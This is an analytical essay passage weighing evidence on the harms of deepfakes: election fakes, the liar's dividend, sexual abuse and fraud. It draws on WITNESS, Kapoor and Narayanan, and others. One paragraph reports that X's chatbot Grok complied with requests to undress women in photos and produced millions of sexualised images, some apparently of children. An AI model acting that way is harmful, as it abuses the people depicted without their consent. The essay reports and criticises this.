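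Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) counted AI fakes that went viral. They found 16 in the British general election, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Europarabct. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes a passage describing the volumes in the American campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate".

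In describing the findings, the IET writes that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact" the European results, while DIGIT reports a lack of evidence of any measurable impact on the American result. Only the second claim follows from a count of viral posts. In *Lessons Learned*, lead researcher Stockwell (2025) describes his team's call for social media platforms to give researchers data on disinformation campaigns. Without such data, nobody outside the companies would see an effect even if one existed.

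In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, had used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis had openly used a clone of his own voice. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams using politicians' faces and 35 were political deceptions.

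Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive case would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. One of the "AI" videos had in fact used a stage actor. They also note that someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict Narendra Modi's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a speech.

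This is good evidence that those fakes did not depend on AI, but weaker evidence about what AI makes possible. A few hundred dollars is a trivial cost for a political party but a substantial one for a teenager, and it has to be paid again for every fake. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the supply of fakes is not what limits misinformation, because people mostly accept falsehoods that suit what they already think, and extra fakes compete for the same partisan audience. They add that this may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where voters already get as much misinformation as they want.

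Their case is stronger on the relative numbers. Cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by about ten to one at an Indian fact-checker, by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh, and by seven to one in the News Literacy Project's collection of falsehoods about the American election. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren’t Very Good* puts the AI share of the American collection at 6 per cent of over 1,000 entries. With the seven-to-one ratio, that implies that about 40 per cent were cheap fakes and about half were neither, such as invented claims in plain text. The two biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about migrants eating pets and the government mishandling hurricane relief, did not depend on AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier points out in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

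Meta's figure is lower still. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) put AI content about elections, politics and social topics at less than 1 per cent of all fact-checked misinformation during that year's major elections. Nick Clegg was then Meta's president of global affairs, so he had an interest in reporting a small number. As worded, the figure also compares political AI content with misinformation on every subject, so the share within political misinformation could be higher. He also mentions that fake videos linked to Russia had appeared on X and Telegram instead, where Meta's count would miss them.

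### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Total counts can obscure a single well-timed fake. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, the philosopher Sorell (2022) argues that a political deepfake succeeds only if it comes at the right moment and gets enough attention from a distracted public. Two cases came close to meeting these conditions. For each, it helps to separate how many people the fake reached, how many believed it, and how many voted differently because of it.

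Two days before Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023, an audio clip appeared online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election. Both called it a fake at once, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI. But Slovakia's 48-hour campaign silence before elections made it harder for politicians and the media to respond. Robert Fico's party Smer then won with about 23 per cent of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.

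The clip spread on Facebook and Telegram, but there is no reliable figure for how many people heard or believed it. Smer won by roughly 148,000 votes, so to change which party came first, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia voters at home. Smer had also led most of that year's polls. The exit polls that wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead are not evidence that the clip worked, because respondents had already voted and had had two days to hear it. A smaller effect is harder to rule out, and it could have mattered, since Fico's coalition had only 79 of the 150 seats in parliament.

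In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, residents got phone calls in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, on the orders of a political consultant. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the call could fool only voters who believed the president was phoning them personally to discourage them from voting. Nobody knows how many did. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, though the call may have kept some people at home.

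Kapoor and Narayanan say a voice impersonator could have done the same job, and they are right, because the call was a single fixed recording. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million under rules that cover robocalls with or without AI, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

The Slovak election is better evidence for Schick's thesis. The forger timed the deepfake well, the targets had little chance to reply, and many voters were ready to believe the accusation. But nobody has shown that the deepfake decided the election, though some people cite it as having done so.

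### What the counts miss

Fact-checkers and researchers can count only the posts they see, mostly public ones in countries with well-funded fact-checkers. In India, parties and their supporters circulate campaign videos in WhatsApp groups, and SPRF (2024) expected misleading deepfakes to be designed mainly for such closed networks. Local races also get less attention, and David Doermann, an AI researcher at the University at Buffalo, told Temple-Raston and Mak (2020) that deepfakes could do substantial damage in them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that WIRED's database may have many gaps, though a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

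These blind spots also hide cheap fakes, so they do not by themselves show that deepfakes matter more. People who count fakes can also misclassify them. In May 2024 a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell calling for more migration looked AI-generated, because her lips did not match her words. Verdict explains that it was genuine footage from 2015 that people were passing off as new.

A count of deceptive items also leaves out AI propaganda that deceives nobody. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with a cuddly AI-generated cartoon of himself and won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan regard this as ordinary image-making that would have cost little without AI. In the United States, a researcher named Schiff, who works with the political scientist Kaylyn Schiff, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan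 hostility. Such fakes can harden opinions even when nobody mistakes them for real footage.

### More AI fakes, and still no proven effect

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest case for calm in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They argue that AI misinformation can change an election only if it is produced in quantity, reaches voters who are already overwhelmed with messages, and persuades them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the other two, because most people get their news from a few sources they trust and persuasion is difficult even with a lot of money. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

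Adverts are an imperfect comparison. Voters know that an advert is meant to persuade them, whereas a forged recording is made to look like news. Simon and Altay point out that people change their minds quickly when they trust the source, as they did on hearing that Queen Elizabeth II had died. A fake that passed for a trusted broadcaster's report might therefore be more persuasive than an advert. An experiment by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger is more directly relevant. As Nieman Lab reported, they found deepfakes of political scandals no better than simpler fabrications at making people believe false things, though the deepfakes they tested were those of about 2020.

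In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide. The new threats CETaS lists for that year's elections include attempts to reduce turnout, financial scams, and more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk. In the Philippine midterms of May 2025, according to Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, AI fakes were becoming more frequent, but cheap fakes were still more widespread.

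The best running count comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that asks its fact-checkers each month how many of their articles concern content made or altered with AI. EDMO reported a record share for October 2025 (EDMO, 2025) and another for December (*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities*, 2026). The share dipped in May and rose again in June (*FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026).

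| Month | Fact-checks about AI content | All fact-checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% |

The number of AI fact-checks was the same in June as in October. The share rose because the fact-checkers published fewer articles overall, and the organisations that respond also change from month to month. EDMO attributes the June rise mainly to AI videos of football fans at the World Cup, many of them sexualised images of women posted to make money. AI fakes have become a regular part of European fact-checkers' work, but the figures cover every subject and record what fact-checkers chose to examine rather than what voters saw.

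In April 2026 the founder of the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa told Agência Brasil (2026) that AI was now a permanent feature of disinformation, and that voters in Brazil, the United States and elsewhere would be "inundated" with AI content in that year's elections. A month after the American midterms of 3 November 2026, it is too early to establish whether fakes changed any votes. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw a particular fake with similar people who did not, and the platforms hold most of the records of who saw what.

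## Sam Gregory's alternative and the harms outside elections

Counts of election fakes leave out most of the people Sam Gregory worries about. Gregory was programme director and later executive director of WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people film abuses and use the footage as evidence. In 2018 he launched "Prepare, Don't Panic", the first global civil society initiative on deepfakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*. He and his colleagues held workshops in places including Brazil, South Africa and Southeast Asia, where they asked journalists, fact-checkers and activists what they feared.

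### Prepare, don't panic

In DW Innovation's *In-Depth Interview*, Gregory lists four concerns that came up in each region. The first was that powerful people would dismiss real footage as fake, and the second was that hardly any journalists had the forensic skills to prove them wrong. The third was that attackers would use sexual fakes, or false evidence of drunkenness or corruption, against journalists and civic leaders, and the fourth was that these attackers would often be domestic. WITNESS (2020) reported that South African activists feared deepfakes from their own government, police or military, whereas Schick gives much of her attention to Russia.

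Gregory shares Schick's main fear. In WITNESS's *In Conversation With National Endowment for Democracy*, he said the most serious effect of deepfakes was to help shift people's default response "from trust to mistrust". An experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) gives this some support. They showed about 2,000 British people versions of Jordan Peele's Obama video. The versions without the ending, where Peele reveals the trick, left more people unsure what to believe but did not fool more of them. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

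Gregory also agreed with Schick that deepfakes would get easier to make. In *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*, a 2020 handbook chapter for journalists, he wrote that convincing synthetic media would keep getting cheaper. But he gave no date, and he did not predict that deepfakes would overtake "shallowfakes", his word for cheap fakes. In the podcast interview *Detecting deepfakes*, he said it was hard to predict when a deepfake would have a large impact on the world. His record looks better than Schick's partly because he made fewer predictions.

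Schick and Gregory knew some of the same people. On 17 September 2020, six weeks after her book came out in Britain, Schick spoke in *Deepfakery*, a series of online talks that WITNESS organised with a studio at MIT. She and Samantha Cole, the Vice reporter who had first written about deepfakes in 2017, discussed deepfakes as weapons against journalists and activists.

Gregory and Schick disagree about how alarming the language on deepfakes should be. The first of the twelve recommendations in WITNESS's *Prepare, Don’t Panic* is to calm the rhetoric, because "our words create many of the harms we fear". In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2019), Gregory said that talk of the "end of truth" helps people who already claim that nothing can be believed. A title containing "Infocalypse" and Hachette UK's line "Deep Fakes are coming, and we are not ready" are the kind of talk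 he meant, though he was not referring to Schick, whose book came out eight months later.

Some evidence supports Gregory's view. In two online experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made participants more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them tell real videos from fakes. However, a short warning just before a video is very different from a book, and Gregory has himself spent years warning people about deepfakes, though more calmly than Schick.

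He and Schick propose many of the same remedies, including tools to detect fakes and authenticate real recordings, but he is more concerned about who gets them. He told DW Innovation that if only the BBC, Deutsche Welle, France 24 and the *New York Times* have good detectors, that leaves out 90 per cent of the world. The clearest demand he heard from journalists and fact-checkers was for a simpler tool for finding earlier copies of a video, so they could show that a clip supposedly from 2020 was really from 2010. WITNESS argued that deepfake detection was "a luxury" without such tools.

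Another slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi was circulating three days before Schick's book appeared. Holroyd (2020) reported in *Facebook labels a second manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi* that it had more than 2.5 million views. Gregory could accept Facebook's decision to label the clip instead of removing it, but thought the company had acted too slowly. He wanted ordinary users to be able to see at once that the clip was a version of an older video.

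Gregory describes authenticating video through "controlled capture", in which an app records the time and place of filming, computes a short code from the file, and signs the result cryptographically. Any later change to the file produces a different code, so the signature no longer matches. This could help the witnesses in Rini's argument, who have no news organisation to vouch for them. But a signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Somebody could still stage a scene or film a fake playing on a screen, so these apps also check for re-recorded video.

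The people who most need to prove their footage is real may be the least able to use such an app safely. Gregory points out that someone who regularly films police violence can't attach a name and an exact location to every clip. WITNESS's *Backgrounder* (2021) warns that authentication tools could expose people to surveillance and exclude those who leave out the extra data. If viewers come to expect a signature, an unsigned video from a frightened witness will look suspicious.

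### Denying real recordings

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a paper they first circulated in 2018. It means the advantage of being able to call a real recording fake. They noticed that this lie becomes more plausible as the public understands deepfakes better. Raising awareness, which is one of Schick's remedies, therefore also helps liars.

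The most famous case comes from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view for weeks, while rumours spread that he was dead. At New Year his government released a video address in which his face looked stiff and his speech seemed odd. Some opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours.

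The soldiers' own broadcast suggests that they did not think the video was a fake, although Meneses writes that they did. Their leader said that the address had reinforced doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, which makes more sense if the sick man in the video really was Bongo. MIT Technology Review reported later in 2019 that forensic examination had found no sign of manipulation. As Gregory notes, a lack of such signs can't prove that a video is genuine, but a stroke explains the stiff face, and Bongo later reappeared in public. The case shows that people were ready to suspect a deepfake, but it is weak evidence that the suspicion caused a coup.

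It is not a clear case of the liar's dividend either, because the people who alleged a fake were the president's opponents and may have been sincere. The same is true of a video released in Myanmar in March 2021, after the army seized power. In it, a detained former chief minister appeared to give evidence of corruption against the deposed leader Aung San Suu Kyi. WITNESS (2021) describes his voice and face as distorted and unnatural, and many viewers suspected a deepfake. Online detectors rated it over 90 per cent likely to be fake, according to a summary of Gregory's *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*.

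The detectors were probably wrong. Gregory said in Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* that the video was more likely a real recording of a forced confession, and that compression had caused the distortions. Calling it a deepfake turned attention away from what the army had probably done to the man in it. The case complicates Gregory's demand for wider access to detectors, since the error was made by people using free tools who couldn't tell when to distrust them. He proposes providing training and experts whom local journalists can call on, along with the software.

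Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain by calling real scandals false. Their study, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024, consisted of five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals from text or video and then saw an invented response from the politician involved. In some responses the politician called the story false and stressed how hard it was to know what was true. In others he called it false and urged supporters to rally against the opponents spreading it. The researchers compared these denials with other reactions, such as an apology or silence.

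When participants had only read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician more than apologising or saying nothing did. The denials mostly failed against video. This counts against the idea that deepfakes created the liar's dividend, because the denials worked on written reports, which liars could dismiss long before AI. But the study predates the video generators of 2025. The denials probably failed against video because participants thought it was hard to fake, and they would have less reason to think so now.

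A study from Sudan shows how that protection could weaken. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men. The recording was authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his post on X and found that 91 per cent expressed distrust of him, while 2 per cent expressed belief. Many commenters argued that AI could not have produced the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, an argument that was good in 2023 but is less convincing now.

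Mohamed also looked at an actual fake from March 2024, in which an AI copy of the army chief Abdel Fattah al-Burhan seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82 per cent were distrustful and 9 per cent trusting. The 82 per cent figure overstates how many people recognised the fake, because a comment counted as distrustful if it rejected either the recording or the story told about it, and some of these commenters thought the recording was real. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. The most common reason was distrust of the person who had posted the recording. The most-liked comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they fit Habgood-Coote's view that people judge recordings by their source.

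Disproving a claim that a recording is fake can take much more work than making the claim. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious recordings to forensic experts. In his TED talk *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory described three audio clips that people had called fake. The experts found that one from Sudan was almost certainly authentic. They could not reach a conclusion on one from West Africa because of background noise and the poor quality of audio taken from social media. The third was a leaked recording of an Indian politician, who insisted it was an AI fake. The experts needed nearly an hour of samples of his real voice before they concluded the recording was at least partly genuine. These three cases were picked for a talk, so they can't show how common such denials are.

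In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and reporters and supporters had filmed the event from many angles. A denial is much harder to check when a resident of a Brazilian favela films a police shooting and may have the only recording. Groups from the favelas told WITNESS in 2019 that the supposed existence of deepfakes would be used to challenge any such video. Euronews has since reported that nearly 200 AI-generated clips of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, gained millions of views, and that experts thought they threatened trust in real footage.

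Schick foresaw that people could dismiss real evidence as fake, but she said little about this in her introduction. Politicians plainly do this, but it is much less certain how often it works against video. The best experiments suggest that until recently it seldom did.

### Sexual abuse

In 2019 the research company Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, twice as many as nine months earlier. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), 96 per cent were pornographic and used the faces of women who had not consented. Only about 600 videos were of other kinds, at a time when politicians were mostly discussing elections.

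The figure is good evidence of what people were posting publicly in 2019, but it is often repeated as if it described deepfakes in general. It also provides little information about ordinary victims. Deeptrace estimated that 99 per cent of the sexual videos showed celebrities, partly because its researchers could search pornography sites but not the private groups where somebody might share a fake of a colleague. In October 2020 the same company, by then called Sensity, found that users of a Telegram bot had made fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women, many of them private individuals.

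Schick knew about this abuse but treated it mainly as the origin of a political danger. An interviewer's summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's website uses the same order of importance, with the threat to liberal democracy first and "involuntary deep-fake pornography" as an example of a privacy problem. Gregory reversed the order, telling DW Innovation that deepfakes had their greatest impact on individual women and their ability to take part in public life. One of his examples is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose attackers circulated a fake sexual video of her in 2018. Her case was both sexual abuse and an attempt to silence a political reporter, so sexual abuse and political harm are harder to separate than Schick's ranking suggests.

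Schick's definition also fits this harm badly. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, and many of the sites that host such videos openly label them as deepfakes. The stricter definition in her book requires disinformation or misinformation, so it would exclude an openly labelled video. Better detectors would not help the victim of such a video much either.

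In August 2024 South Korean journalists reported on Telegram groups whose members shared sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, students and teachers, often sorted by school. Police had recorded 297 cases of deepfake sex crime in the first seven months of the year, compared with 180 in all of 2023, and many of the suspects were teenagers. These numbers are a minimum because they depend on victims finding out and going to the police, and publicity can raise them even if the abuse stays the same. Online lists from the public named hundreds of affected schools, but nobody had checked every entry.

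The largest known case began at the end of 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The sample makes this estimate better than most, but the group counted sexualised images whether or not the person shown had agreed, so the number made without consent must be lower. X restricted the feature in January 2026, after regulators in several countries intervened.

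Lawmakers have acted faster on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. In September 2024 South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It targets the tools, as Habgood-Coote recommended, but it is too early to know whether it works.

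### Fraud

Fraud had also begun before Schick's book came out. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary as the caller asked. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the case that August, relying on the firm's insurer, which believed that the thieves had used AI to copy the boss's voice. The thieves were never caught, and no forensic report has shown that they needed AI, since a good impressionist might have managed the call. An essay in *Inference* mentions only "voice-changing technology".

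The evidence is better for the theft from Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the officer and several colleagues, which the thieves had made from existing footage, according to the police. The call reassured him, and he made 15 transfers totalling about 25 million dollars. The deepfake clearly mattered, because it overcame the suspicion that an ordinary scam email had aroused.

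Deepfakes have a clearer record of success in fraud than in elections, perhaps because a thief needs to fool only one person long enough to get a payment, while a political forger has to reach thousands of voters and change their minds. Schick included fraud among the harms to private people, but both of these victims were companies. She also gave fraud much less weight than politics.

The scale of deepfake fraud is hard to establish. The US Federal Trade Commission said in March 2025 that Americans had reported losing 2.95 billion dollars to impostor scams in 2024. That total covers everyone who pretended to be a relative, a bank or an official, mostly by ordinary calls, texts and emails. It does not separate out the scams that used AI. Euronews wrote in February 2026 that deepfake scams on social media were reaching record levels. But victims often don't know whether the voice they heard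 was synthetic, and many never report the crime, so even careful official counts will miss some deepfake fraud and mislabel some of the rest.
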